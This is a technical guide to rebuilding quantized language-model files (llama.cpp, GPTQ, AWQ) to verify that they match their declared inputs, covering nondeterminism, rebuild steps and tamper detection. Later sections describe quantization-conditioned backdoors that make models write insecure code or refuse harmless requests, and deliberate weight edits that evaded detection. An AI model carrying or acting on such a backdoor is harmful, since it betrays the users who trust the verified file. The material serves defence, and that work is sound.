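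An x86 processor with different instructions is a plausible explanation, but a different compiler version could also be responsible. The researchers never identified the publisher's environment. Their unsuccessful pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also used b3772.

In that pilot, the two builds with contraction off matched each other but not bartowski's file. Turning contraction off makes rebuilds match each other, but it can't reproduce a file that the publisher made with contraction on. To rebuild older files, the rebuilder needs the publisher's settings, even if they were a poor choice.

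llama.cpp's developers have since made the program itself easier to rebuild. bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, changed the build script so that people who want a reproducible build can avoid tailoring the program to one computer. bmwiedemann was working on reproducible builds for openSUSE, another version of Linux, and had found that different machines compiled llama.cpp into different programs. The developers accepted the change in January 2025, too late to help with b3772. Separately, Liu and Tsai found that b9222 no longer tailors the quantization code to the computer that compiles it.

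### ggufpacker and the proposed default

Liu and Tsai credit earlier engineers with finding the cause of the mismatches and the remedy. The developer theadamdanielsson created ggufpacker, which stores the inputs and settings for a set of quantized files so others can recreate them. The project tests these recipes on several machines through a public automated service and publishes attestations, which are signed statements that the results matched.

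In July 2026, theadamdanielsson also submitted pull request 25353, a proposed change to llama.cpp that turns contraction off only for `ggml-quants.c`, the source file that contains the scale search. In the request, theadamdanielsson reported that contraction made k-quants differ between platforms and that the fix left perplexity effectively unchanged. Liu and Tsai independently confirmed both findings, located the differences within the files and measured how many published models the problem might affect.

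The request was still open in September 2026, so llama.cpp's maintainers had not yet made the setting a default. Anyone can already use the same option when compiling llama.cpp, but a default would help many more people, since most publishers probably don't know that their compiler affects the weights. Liu and Tsai recommend merging the request, and their results support this for new files. The main drawback is that Mac users' k-quants would no longer match those they made before the change. Rebuilders already have to use the publisher's release of llama.cpp, so this shouldn't cause them much difficulty if the publisher recorded which release it was.

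The change wouldn't help with existing files. According to the project's own reports, for files made before the fix, ggufpacker could recreate Q8_0 exactly, but most k-quants needed a correction file listing the remaining differences. The project doesn't attest to files that need such a correction. A correction file can save storage space, but it proves nothing about how somebody made the original, because it could contain a malicious edit as easily as a rounding difference.

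With contraction off, publishers would still have to record their build environment, but the essential record for most files would shrink to the llama.cpp release, the setting and the processor type.

### Why not check a sample of the blocks?

llama.cpp quantizes each superblock separately, so a rebuilder might hope to save time by recalculating only a few. This works well against someone who has altered much of the file, but badly against someone who has made a few precise edits. If a file has *N* superblocks, an attacker has changed *m* of them and the rebuilder checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one change is:

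**P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)**

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If an attacker changed 100 of them, the rebuilder would have to check about 800,000, or 3% of the file, for a 95% chance of finding at least one changed superblock. If the attacker changed only one, the rebuilder would have to check 95% of the file for the same chance of finding it.

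The rebuilder would save less effort than these numbers suggest. Recalculating even one superblock requires the original weights and some assurance that they are genuine. An ordinary hash covers the whole source file, so the rebuilder would have to download all 14 gigabytes to check it. They may as well then quantize the whole model, which llama.cpp can do without a GPU. Liu and Tsai also recommend a full rebuild wherever the result is repeatable.

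### Carrying out the rebuild

Suppose a rebuilder wants to check the volunteer's Q4_K_M version of Heron.

1. **Collect the inputs.** Download the published file, the volunteer's 16-bit GGUF file and the calibration file. Compare their hashes with the manifest, if there is one. Rebuild the 16-bit file from the evaluated checkpoint as well.

2. **Copy the tensor formats.** Read the format of every tensor from the header of the published file. llama.cpp's quantization program accepts these through its `--tensor-type` option. A tool can help with a long list, but it may guess. gguf-clone's *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates* describes a program that takes the most common format as its default and works out the exceptions by rules of thumb. Its output needs checking against the header.

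3. **Compile the right release.** Download the source code of the llama.cpp release that the volunteer used, and compile it with the recorded compiler, processor type and settings. To turn contraction off, configure the build with:

   `cmake -B build -DCMAKE_C_FLAGS="-ffp-contract=off"`

If the volunteer left no record of the environment, an x86 computer is the best one to try first for a recent release, since the default x86 build doesn't fuse operations.

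4. **Quantize the model.** The guide distributed by Debian gives the order of the command as options, input file, output file and format. For Heron, it might look like this:

   `llama-quantize --imatrix heron-imatrix.gguf --tensor-type attn_v=q6_k heron-f16.gguf heron-rebuilt.gguf Q4_K_M`

This example changes the format of only one kind of tensor, and a real command may need many more such options. The path after `--imatrix` should be exactly the one stored in the published file.

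5. **Compare the files.** Start with the SHA-256 hash of each whole file. If the hashes differ, compare the tensors and the metadata separately, as for a format conversion.

6. **Check the formats before the compiler.** If some tensors differ, make sure that every rebuilt tensor has the same format as the original. A wrong format is easy to find and correct. If all the formats agree, try the other contraction setting, then another processor type or compiler. Change one thing at a time and record how many tensors match, since a rise from 193 to 335 shows exactly which setting was missing.

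7. **Publish the result.** Report the hashes of all the inputs and both output files, the full commands and the build environment. If only the tensors match, the report should say so and list the differences in the metadata. Someone else can then repeat the rebuild without having to guess any of the settings again.

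## Quantization that depends on calibration data or GPU arithmetic

llama.cpp can round the same weights to the same integers on different computers, provided each rebuilder starts with the publisher's calibration file. Making that file again is much harder, because somebody has to run the model. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods of quantizing models for GPUs, share the problem, since both run the model as part of the quantization.

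### Making a calibration file

Each weight in a tensor multiplies an input, called an activation, that the model calculated in an earlier step. An error in a weight matters more if its input is usually large. If one weight's input is typically 10 and another's is 0.1, an error of 0.01 in each weight changes the result by 0.1 and 0.001 respectively. The calibration file records how large each input tends to be, so that the quantizer can keep errors smaller in the weights with larger inputs.

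llama.cpp includes a program for this, llama-imatrix, which works in three steps:

1. It splits the sample text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and groups the tokens into chunks.
2. It runs the model on each chunk. Whenever a tensor receives its inputs, the program squares each one and adds the square to a running total for that input.
3. It saves the totals and the number of tokens.

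The file would take up only a few megabytes for a model like Heron, because a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor has almost 17 million weights but only 4,096 inputs.

The publisher's command matters as much as the calibration text. llama.cpp's guide says the program ignores the model's output tensor by default and can merge calibration files made from different texts. Qwen's instructions for its own models use `--chunk 512` and describe the number as the length of each chunk, but the llama.cpp guide says the option skips that many chunks at the start of the text. Someone who copies Qwen's command into a version of llama.cpp that follows the guide would leave out the first 512 chunks.

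### Trying to make the same file again

In Liu and Tsai's census, 62 of the 198 files have metadata that records the use of a calibration file. To test whether a rebuilder could recreate a calibration file, they chose the Qwen3.5-0.8B repository, whose model card links to the sample text. They checked the text's hash and used the llama.cpp release named on the card to run the model on an Arm processor and an x86 processor.

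The new files had the same 186 entries and token counts as the published one, but none of the 186 sets of totals was bit-identical. The median difference from the published values was about 5.5 parts in 100,000 on both processors, and the two new files differed from each other by about 2.2 parts in 100,000. Each total depends on calculations in every earlier layer, so rounding differences can build up.

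Turning off floating-point contraction fixed the quantization step but didn't change the calibration file produced on the Arm processor. Liu and Tsai suspect that the publisher's computer added the numbers in a way they didn't test. A GPU is a plausible explanation, since the llama.cpp guide recommends one for speed, but Liu and Tsai tested only CPUs.

After reproducing all 335 tensors, they quantized the model again, replacing only the calibration file with their own. This time, 141 of the 335 tensors differed. A tensor counts as different if a single bit changes, so the result doesn't show how many weights were affected.

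Publishers should therefore release the calibration file itself, with its hash in the manifest. A rebuilder can still use the sample text and the full command to make a rough copy and look for large discrepancies. If honestly made copies usually agree to within a few parts in 100,000, as they did for this one small model, a total that is 20% too high needs an explanation.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the publisher chose the calibration data in good faith. In principle, a malicious publisher could pick text, or edit the totals, so that quantization introduces larger errors in the weights behind a particular safety behavior, and an honest rebuild would reproduce those errors.

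### How GPTQ passes errors along

GPTQ tries to preserve each layer's output instead of each separate weight. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, define the goal as finding quantized weights Ŵ that minimize

**‖WX − ŴX‖²**

where W is the original tensor and X contains the inputs it receives when the model reads the sample text. The method relies on the fact that inputs are often related. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, making one weight slightly larger can compensate for having rounded the other down.

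For each tensor, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the sample text through the model, collects the inputs and calculates **H = 2XXᵀ**. The numbers on the diagonal of H are twice the sums of squares that llama.cpp keeps in its calibration file. The others describe how each pair of inputs varies together.
2. It adds a small constant, 1% of the average diagonal value, to the diagonal. This makes the next step more stable.
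3. It inverts H and splits the inverse into a triangular matrix U and its mirror image, so that H⁻¹ = UᵀU. This is a Cholesky factorization, and it gives the program all the correction factors in advance.
4. It rounds the first column of weights to the nearest available values.
5. It corrects every later column to compensate for the rounding error, then rounds the next column, and continues to the end.

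If *w*ⱼ is a weight in the column being rounded and *q*ⱼ its rounded value, the correction to a later weight *w*ₖ in the same row is:

**wₖ ← wₖ − (wⱼ − qⱼ) × Uⱼₖ / Uⱼⱼ**

To make better use of the GPU, the program applies corrections immediately only within a batch of 128 columns. It saves the corrections to later columns and applies them together when the batch is finished.

These corrections make GPTQ accurate, but they also spread small differences. Suppose two GPUs have calculated slightly different values for a weight because they rounded earlier corrections differently. The rounded values are whole numbers, and U*ⱼₖ*/U*ⱼⱼ* is −0.5, so half of the first weight's error is added to the second:

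| | First GPU | Second GPU |
|---|---|---|
| First weight before rounding | 2.4999 | 2.5001 |
| Stored integer | **2** | **3** |
| Rounding error | 0.4999 | −0.4999 |
| Second weight, originally 1.4, after correction | 1.65 | 1.15 |
| Stored integer | **2** | **1** |

A difference of 0.0002 changed both integers. Without the correction, both GPUs would have rounded the second weight to 1. In a real tensor, the first weight's error would affect every later weight in its row, and each of those could cross a rounding boundary and pass on a different error.

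Frantar and colleagues found a more serious numerical problem in an earlier form of the calculation, which repeatedly updated the inverse of H. The accumulated errors could push weights in the wrong direction and ruin a layer. They found that this almost certainly happened in at least a few layers of any model larger than a few billion weights. The Cholesky factorization and the added constant prevent such failures, but they don't make different GPUs round identically.

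### The same GPTQ run on different GPUs

While studying better sets of values for quantized weights, Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026, *SHq*) measured how far numerical noise can make GPTQ results diverge. They quantized Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to 3 bits on NVIDIA H200, L40S and RTX A6000 GPUs. On the H200 they also repeated the run with batches half as wide, which changes only the order in which the program adds the corrections.

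Running the same code and inputs on the same type of GPU gave identical bits. One run on an L40S, repeated a week later, matched in every weight. But changing the type of GPU, or halving the batch width, changed 41–42% of the weights. That is almost 200 times the share changed by the compiler setting that causes trouble in llama.cpp, which was about 0.22% in Liu and Tsai's test.

The four models performed about equally well. Helcig and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of the original model and found no difference they could distinguish from chance. A rebuilder therefore can't use a good score to determine which of two GPTQ files came from the declared process.

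This result comes from one model at one bit width. The researchers' version of GPTQ also chose new scales from the corrected weights after every 16 columns, which gave differences another way to spread. An ordinary 4-bit GPTQ file might vary less. But a rebuilder using a different GPU from the original should expect a mismatch, and should not treat even a very large one as evidence of tampering.

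### AWQ's search for scaling factors

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) avoids passing errors from column to column. Lin, Tang and colleagues (*AWQ*, 2023) found that a small share of the weights matters far more than the rest. Rounding OPT-6.7B, an older language model, to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weights with the largest inputs at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39.

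Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one tensor is awkward to process on a GPU. AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding them and divides their inputs by the same factor, so the product is unchanged except for rounding. Doubling a weight usually doesn't change its group's scale, so the rounding error is half as large relative to the weight. This gave the OPT model the same perplexity, 11.39, without any 16-bit weights.

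The program chooses the factors like this:

1. It runs the model on sample text and calculates the average absolute size of each input, s_X.
2. It tries several values of a single number, α, between 0 and 1. Each value gives a set of factors **s = s_X^α**, so α = 0 leaves the weights alone and α = 1 scales them most strongly.
3. For each α, it quantizes the scaled weights and measures how far the layer's output is from the original.
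4. It keeps the α with the smallest error, then limits unusually large weights if that reduces the error further.

Two GPUs could produce different values of α if the errors in step 3 were almost equal, and this would change the whole tensor. For an input with an average size of 4, for example, the factor is 2 when α is 0.5 and about 2.3 when α is 0.6. More often, the GPUs should get the same α and slightly different values of s_X, which matters only for weights close to a rounding boundary.

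Some evidence suggests that α is often an easy choice. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports that AWQ chose α = 0 for 1,371 of 1,376 tensors of one kind in a DeepSeek model, and that the choice depended largely on the model, not the calibration data. When α is 0, the factors are all 1 and errors in s_X have no effect. But the paper didn't compare GPUs, and it used 4-bit formats with unusually little room for scaling. In another group of DeepSeek layers, the choice split almost evenly between 0 and 0.1.

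There is no known test of AWQ files comparable to the GPTQ one, on one machine or several. Liu and Tsai didn't test AWQ or GPTQ, and say that honest runs of either may produce different outputs. AWQ is probably easier to reproduce than GPTQ because it has fewer ways for a small difference to spread, but this hasn't been measured.

### FP8 and FP4

FP8 and FP4 files store weights as 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers. Nobody appears to have measured their repeatability across GPUs either, and the format's name is little help in predicting it because it doesn't identify the quantization method. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, gives every 16 weights a shared 8-bit scale and adds one 32-bit scale for the tensor. A program can convert weights to NVFP4 by plain rounding or with GPTQ, and Helcig and colleagues did both.

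Plain rounding should be easy to repeat. As in Q8_0, each block's scale depends only on its largest absolute weight. The order in which a computer examines 16 numbers doesn't affect which is largest, though it may affect their sum. Some newer methods instead search for a better scale, and near ties can then cause the same problem as in llama.cpp's k-quants.

A rebuilder also needs to know whether the file contains activation scales. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) explains that static quantization fixes these scales beforehand from calibration data, while dynamic quantization calculates them as the model runs. Only static scales are stored in the file, and because they come from running the model, they can differ between GPUs even if every weight matches.

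### Why GPUs get different sums

A GPU calculates a long sum by splitting it among many small processing units and combining their partial results. Computers round after each addition, as in the merging example with 256 and 1, so splitting the sum differently can give a different answer.

The order can change between runs if the units add their results to a shared total as soon as they finish, which programmers call an atomic add. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI lab Thinking Machines, argues that this common explanation for variable results usually doesn't apply to language models, because running one typically involves no atomic adds. The post's main explanation, which the software developer Willison quotes in a summary, is that online services process requests in batches, the batch size depends on how busy the service is, and the GPU may add numbers differently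 for different batch sizes. Someone quantizing a model can choose the batch size and record it.

Differences between machines come mostly from the choice of kernel, the small program that carries out an operation on the GPU. NVIDIA's libraries contain different kernels for different types of GPU. In *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, Icey reported that the same program, run with the same inputs on two machines, produced sums that differed by about 0.000015 or 0.00003. NVIDIA warns that results from its cuBLASDx library may change with the GPU's architecture, the number of threads, or how the matrix is arranged in memory. In older documentation for cuBLAS, its main library for matrix calculations, NVIDIA promised identical bits only for the same version on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units, according to a user who quoted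 it in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*.

Results don't seem to vary between individual GPUs of the same type. Cankaya, in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), got identical results on different cards when the software, kernels and number of GPUs were the same. The one exception was a model quantized with GPTQ, which gave different results in repeated runs when vLLM, a program for serving models, used a particular kernel. Switching to another kernel solved the problem. The test concerned running finished models, but calibration also runs the model, so one such kernel would be enough to make its results vary.

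Spreading the work over more GPUs also adds variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a model's predictions were generally less stable on four GPUs than on two.

### What deterministic settings promise

Many quantization tools use PyTorch, which has several settings for repeatable results. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) says these settings can limit variation on one platform, device and release. As with the random seeds in a merge, they don't guarantee the same results on a different platform, device or release.

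| Setting | What it does | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.manual_seed(0)` | Repeats PyTorch's random numbers | Random numbers from other libraries, which need their own seeds |
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | Uses a repeatable version of each operation, or stops with an error if PyTorch knows there is none | Results on another type of GPU |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | Stops PyTorch from timing several convolution methods and using the fastest | Results on another type of GPU |
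| `sdpa_kernel(...)` | Restricts the attention calculation to a chosen implementation | Results from a different release |

The last setting, the attention implementation, is easy to overlook. PyTorch has several implementations of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, and they add numbers in different orders. GPTQ and AWQ only need to run the model forwards, and each implementation can repeat its own results in that case, but results may differ between implementations.

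A PyTorch setting can't control choices made by the quantization tool, such as GPTQ's batch width. The publisher has to record this width, the column order, the constant added to H, and the number and length of the text samples. The options for calibration files in llama.cpp's guide don't include one for deterministic arithmetic.

Stronger guarantees are possible. NVIDIA's CUB library has a `gpu_to_gpu` mode that gives the same sum on different GPUs by sorting numbers into a fixed set of size ranges before adding them. For CPUs, Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* describes oneMKL library modes that guarantee bit-identical results under certain conditions. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) introduces ReproFuse, a set of kernels that gave identical results for a model's matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. ReproFuse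 uses fused multiply-add instructions throughout. These instructions cause mismatches in llama.cpp only because some builds use them and others don't.

A quantization tool would benefit from such kernels only if it were built on them. GPTQ would also need a repeatable Cholesky factorization, because ReproFuse covers only the matrix multiplications.

### Making these files checkable

The easiest approach is to publish the intermediate statistics and do the final rounding on a CPU. llama.cpp already works this way, and Liu and Tsai's exact rebuilds depended on it. AWQ could do the same, since its scaling factors take up about as much space as a llama.cpp calibration file. If the publisher released those factors and the limits on large weights, the rebuilder would only need to multiply, divide and round. The rebuilder would accept the publisher's factors but could check every stored integer.

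GPTQ is a poor fit for this approach because H is large, with a row and a column for every input. Suppose Heron has 32 layers, each with three groups of 4,096 inputs and one group of 11,008. Stored as 32-bit numbers, its H matrices would take up about 22 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the model. Each matrix is symmetric, so the publisher could leave out almost half of it, but the download would still be about 11 gigabytes. The rebuilder would then have to repeat the factorization and corrections in exactly the same order. A CPU library with a fixed order of addition might make this possible, but that would need testing.

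For GPTQ, fixing the exact hardware and software is more practical. The manifest should name the GPU model and the number of GPUs, the versions of the driver, CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU programming software), PyTorch and the quantization tool, and all the settings that affect the order of addition. A rebuilder can then rent the same type of GPU at modest cost, since Frantar and colleagues quantized a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one A100. Publishers should first repeat the run on a second card of the same type, which would catch an unrepeatable kernel before anyone else tries to rebuild the model.

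The main drawback is that hardware goes out of service, and an old GPU can't be archived for download the way Debian can archive old compilers. A publisher who expects people to check a file years later should choose a method that can run entirely on a CPU, or have several rebuilders check the file soon after release and publish their signed results. If neither is possible, the remaining option is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a record of the quantization as it happens.

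## What to do when the rebuilt file differs

Many mismatches come from mistakes in the rebuild. It makes sense to rule those out first and check the compiler last, because testing each new environment requires compiling llama.cpp and quantizing the model again.

### Checking the rebuild itself

The rebuilder should first rehash every input, including the calibration file. An incomplete download or a source file the publisher has since replaced can change almost every tensor, and the results of later checks will not make sense until the input is corrected.

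Running the quantization twice on one machine will expose an intermittent hardware fault, but not a processor that makes the same mistake every time. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) cites studies of large computer fleets in which roughly one processor core in a thousand gave wrong results without reporting an error. The rebuilder should repeat the work on a second computer of the same type before announcing a mismatch.

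The comparison can also be wrong. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) investigated model files that couldn't write working code. The files came from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models at home. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original checkpoints to find out whether they had been converted badly. The first comparison hashed the tensors in the order each file stored them and reported no matches. Patodiya then compared each tensor's format, shape and bytes regardless of its position. Four of the files matched completely, and the fifth matched after a change of format. If the overall tensor hash from llama.cpp's hashing program differs, the hashes for individual tensors are worth checking before looking for a deeper cause.

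Patodiya made a worse mistake in an earlier version of the study, concluding that Ollama's files were defective conversions because bartowski's versions worked better. But only bartowski had used a calibration file. When Patodiya rebuilt the files by Ollama's method, the apparent defects disappeared.

Another publisher's download is therefore a poor substitute for a rebuild, even if it has the same format name. It may also be a copy of the file being checked, in which case it provides no independent check. Patodiya found one of the five Ollama files on Hugging Face under three other names. Two of the copies were identical byte for byte, and the third had the same tensors with different metadata.

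### What the pattern of differences suggests

Once the inputs and the comparison are sound, the rebuilder can separate the metadata from the tensors and see which tensors differ. The pattern often points to the cause:

| What differs | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Only a file path, name or license in the metadata | A different folder, or another version of the converter | Check that the tokenizer, chat template and calculation settings match |
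| One file has an extra tensor | Different handling of the output layer during conversion | Rebuild the 16-bit file from the checkpoint |
| Nearly every tensor, although the formats agree | The wrong source weights | Check the model's revision and the source file's hash |
| Whole tensors have another format | The publisher's own choices, or a preset that changed between releases | Copy the formats from the published file |
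| A thin scatter of scales and codes across many tensors | Floating-point contraction or another compiler difference | Change the contraction setting, then the processor type |
| Many tensors, although the formats and build settings are right | A different calibration file | Get the publisher's file |
| Codes differ only in blocks where every weight is zero | A different processor type | Compare the decoded weights |

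Metadata differences need to be checked one by one, because some could affect the model's output. In the four Ollama files that matched immediately, the names, license, default sampling settings and two tokenizer flags differed from those in Patodiya's rebuilds. A license has no effect on what the model writes, but a tokenizer flag might. Patodiya gave both versions of each file the same 15 programming tasks and got identical answers, though this test can't rule out that the flags would change the output on other tasks.

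Formats can differ even if the publisher used an ordinary preset. The fifth file was Ollama's Q2_K version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Of its 197 tensors, 32 were in Q2_K where Patodiya's rebuild, following the current llama.cpp preset, had Q3_K, probably because Ollama used an older llama.cpp release. With the formats corrected, all 197 matched.

llama.cpp also substitutes another format when a tensor's dimensions don't suit the requested one. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B has rows of 896 weights, which don't divide evenly into superblocks of 256. In its 2- and 3-bit files, between 96 and 144 of the 169 weight matrices are therefore in a 4-bit format instead. Ollama's files use IQ4_NL for these and Patodiya's rebuilds used Q4_0.

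If the formats agree but the tensors still differ, the publisher's Q8_0 file is a useful control. Q8_0 involves no scale search, so a match shows that the source weights are right. Liu and Tsai reproduced the Q8_0 file of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but not the Q4_K_M file, so the problem arose during the scale search, not in the source file.

Contraction causes a recognizable pattern of differences. When Liu and Tsai compared default builds on two processors, about 12 in every 10,000 bytes storing scales and offsets differed, compared with between 3 and 4 in every 10,000 bytes storing codes. If differences are spread thinly through the k-quant tensors and occur most often in the scales, the rebuilder should try the other contraction setting first.

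If all but one tensor matches, compiler differences are a less convincing explanation, because so many exact matches would be very unlikely in the wrong environment. In Liu and Tsai's two examples, the all-zero blocks described earlier caused the mismatch. The rebuilder can check for this by multiplying out the scales and codes in both versions and comparing the resulting weights. If they are all the same, the report should say that the weights match although the bytes don't. If any differ, the rebuilder should repeat the work on another machine and ask the publisher for an explanation.

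### When more than one file is acceptable

Suppose the volunteer who quantized Heron recorded everything except which of two computers did the work. If both are still available, a rebuilder can make a file on each and accept the published file if it matches either one. In the notation used earlier, the verifier checks whether:

**Q ∈ {T(W, recipe, C, M; E) : E ∈ 𝓔′}**

Here 𝓔′ is the set of environments the publisher might have used. Two or more of these environments often produce the same file. For example, Liu and Tsai's four builds of llama.cpp release b10448 produced only two versions of a Q4_K_M file.

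Accepting any file in the set is safe, because each is what the declared inputs produce on a real machine. A dishonest publisher could choose between them but couldn't add anything. However, all the tensors in a file have to match the same environment. If the rebuilder accepted a file in which some tensors matched one environment and the rest matched another, a publisher could combine tensors in ways that no honest run would.

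To reject a file, the rebuilder also needs to know that the set is complete. Liu and Tsai couldn't know this when their rebuilds of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed to match. They had no record of the publisher's environment, so there was always another compiler or processor to try.

A verifier who allows a margin of error still needs a record of the hardware the developer used. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) examined this problem for training records, which a verifier checks by repeating the training steps and measuring how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. In one example, a verifier with an RTX 4090 graphics card sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ when repeating its own work and sets that as the limit. An honest developer who trained the same small model on a Tesla V100 could have errors as large as 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the limit. To choose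 a fair limit, the verifier has to test the hardware that the developer used.

### How honest differences compare with tampering

A rebuilder who can't find the publisher's environment may still hope to tell from the size of the differences whether somebody has edited the file. Liu and Tsai tested this by comparing honest rebuilds with copies they had deliberately altered. They measured how far each weight moved, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor.

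Contraction changed 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, and half of those moved by less than 0.014 standard deviations. In the Q5_K_M file, it changed only 0.056%, by even smaller amounts. Contraction usually shifts a block's scale slightly, which moves the block's weights by much less than one step, the gap between one code and the next. Editing a code moves its weight by at least one step, which in Q4_K is typically about 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly 20 times the median change from contraction.

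The researchers then took honest rebuilds and moved randomly chosen codes by one step. To detect the edits, they counted the weights that had moved by more than a fixed threshold. They looked for the smallest share of edited weights at which this count almost always distinguished altered tensors from honest ones. For Q4_K, this share was 0.02% if the verifier knew which two builds to compare. It was 0.005% for Q5_K and 0.05% for Q6_K, where one step is so small that most edits fell below the threshold.

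Few verifiers know that much about the environment. Across the other pairs of environments that Liu and Tsai examined, honest differences put up to ten times as many weights over the limit, so a verifier who had to allow for all of them could detect only much larger alterations:

| What the verifier must allow for | Smallest detectable share of edited Q4_K weights | Random edits that could go unnoticed in a 1.5-billion-weight model |
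|---|---|---|
| Two known builds on one Mac | 0.02% | About 200,000 |
| Five pairs of environments | 0.2% | About 2 million |

Bartowski's published version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell within the honest range. This is consistent with an honest build in an environment that Liu and Tsai didn't find, but a version with a few edits could also have passed.

The figures in the table apply only to randomly scattered edits, which a real attacker has no reason to make. When Liu and Tsai chose edits deliberately, none of their statistics detected them, and some of the edits still changed the model's answers.

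Tolerances have worked better for checking individual runs of a model. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, measured how much the result of each operation varied between four types of GPU, then rejected results outside that range. None of the attacks they designed to stay within the measured limits succeeded, and the system rejected no honest results. With looser limits based on the largest rounding errors possible in theory, up to 2.4% of attacks on one model succeeded.

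That success probably doesn't carry over to quantized files. TAO identifies the weights by their exact hashes and allows a tolerance only for the arithmetic done with them. Quantization can turn a rounding error in the seventh digit into a whole step between codes, so any tolerance for stored weights has to be much wider. For GPTQ it would have to be wider still, because honest runs on different GPUs differed in over 40% of the weights.

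A near match can rule out crude tampering, such as a completely different model under the same name, but it doesn't verify the file. The rebuilder should report the result as "unresolved" and list the environments tried, with the number of tensors that matched in each.

Anyone who needs a quantized file with a known history can use the rebuilt one without waiting for the difference to be explained. The rebuilder made that file from known inputs, and it should perform about as well as the published one if the two differ only in rounding.

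### Checking a random sample

Checking only a sample of a file's blocks can reduce the work, but it can't explain a mismatch. If honest machines produce different results for some blocks, a difference in a sampled block is as ambiguous as a difference in the whole file. Sampling makes sense only when the rebuilder can reproduce an honest block exactly.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, developed random checks so that customers could confirm that a storage company still held their data without downloading it. The exact formula given earlier for the chance of detection, *P*, is awkward to solve for the number of checks, *k*. If an attacker has changed *m* of a model file's *N* superblocks, a simpler formula gives a number of checks that is always enough:

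**k = (N / m) × ln(1 / (1 − P))**

For a 95% chance of detection, the logarithm is about 3, so the earlier example of 100 altered superblocks out of 27 million needs about 270,000 × 3 = 810,000 checks. If the attacker has changed 1% of the superblocks, 300 checks are enough.

The rebuilder also has to know that each sampled block belongs to the published file. The publisher could make this possible by building a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers two hashes below it, and signing only the top hash. Liu and Tsai calculate that the proof for one superblock would contain 25 hashes, or about 800 bytes. The proofs for 810,000 checks would total about 0.65 gigabytes, or several times less if they shared hashes.

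Recalculating a superblock also requires its original 256 weights. If the publisher has signed a Merkle tree for the source file too, each check takes about 2.3 kilobytes, made up of 144 bytes of quantized data, 512 bytes of source weights and two proofs. The 810,000 checks would then require about 1.8 gigabytes of downloads, compared with about 18 gigabytes for both complete files. But if only ten superblocks were altered, finding at least one with the same probability would take about seven million checks and 16 gigabytes, almost as much as a full rebuild. Sharing hashes would reduce this download too, but the rebuilder would still have a 5% chance of missing every edit.

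None of these savings are available with the ordinary hashes that publishers provide today, so for now a full rebuild remains the better choice.

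## What a matching rebuild does not prove

An exact match shows that the stated process produces the published file from the stated inputs, but it is no evidence that those inputs were sound. If the input checkpoint is harmful, a correctly performed rebuild can reproduce the harm.

Liu and Tsai set out which attacks on the weights and the calibration file a rebuild can expose. The table adds two other faults:

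| Fault | Would an exact rebuild expose it? |
|---|---|
| The volunteer altered weights during or after quantization | Yes, if honest rebuilds always agree |
| The volunteer started from a different checkpoint than the one declared | Yes |
| Someone prepared the checkpoint to misbehave after quantization | No |
| The volunteer chose a harmful calibration file | No, but the manifest identifies the file |
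| The recipe ruins the model | No |

### Behavior that appears only after quantization

Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight, and an attacker can exploit this by preparing a checkpoint that behaves well at full precision but badly after quantization. Researchers call this a quantization-conditioned backdoor. Most backdoors need a trigger in the user's message, such as a secret phrase, but this kind can work without one because quantization activates it.

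*Mind the Gap* demonstrated such attacks on three language models and nine GGUF formats. After quantization, the models wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker had chosen, or refused harmless requests. The full-precision and quantized versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusals.

Suppose someone had prepared Heron's checkpoint in this way. It would pass the lab's tests. The volunteer could then quantize it honestly and produce a harmful file. The signatures would still be valid, and a rebuilder would get the same hash. The attacker wouldn't need access to the volunteer's computer, but would need people to quantize the checkpoint in a common format. The danger is greatest when a checkpoint comes from a little-known uploader, but an insider at a lab could do the same.

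### Defenses tested in 2026

Some defenses change the model so that quantization no longer activates the backdoor. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose one called QVec. It quantizes the weights once, measures how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weights a little in the opposite direction before quantizing them again:

**W′ = W − α(W_q − W)**

W_q contains the quantized weights, converted back to ordinary numbers, and α sets the size of the shift. For example, with a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.56 rounds to 0.6. If α is 0.3, QVec first changes the weight to 0.548, which rounds to 0.5.

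Yang and colleagues report that QVec suppressed every malicious behavior they tested in language models while preserving the models' abilities. However, they chose α partly by checking which value best stopped the attack, and a defender can't do that without knowing what the attack does.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, developed a defense that doesn't require any knowledge of the attack:

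1. Run the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and save the inputs that each layer receives.
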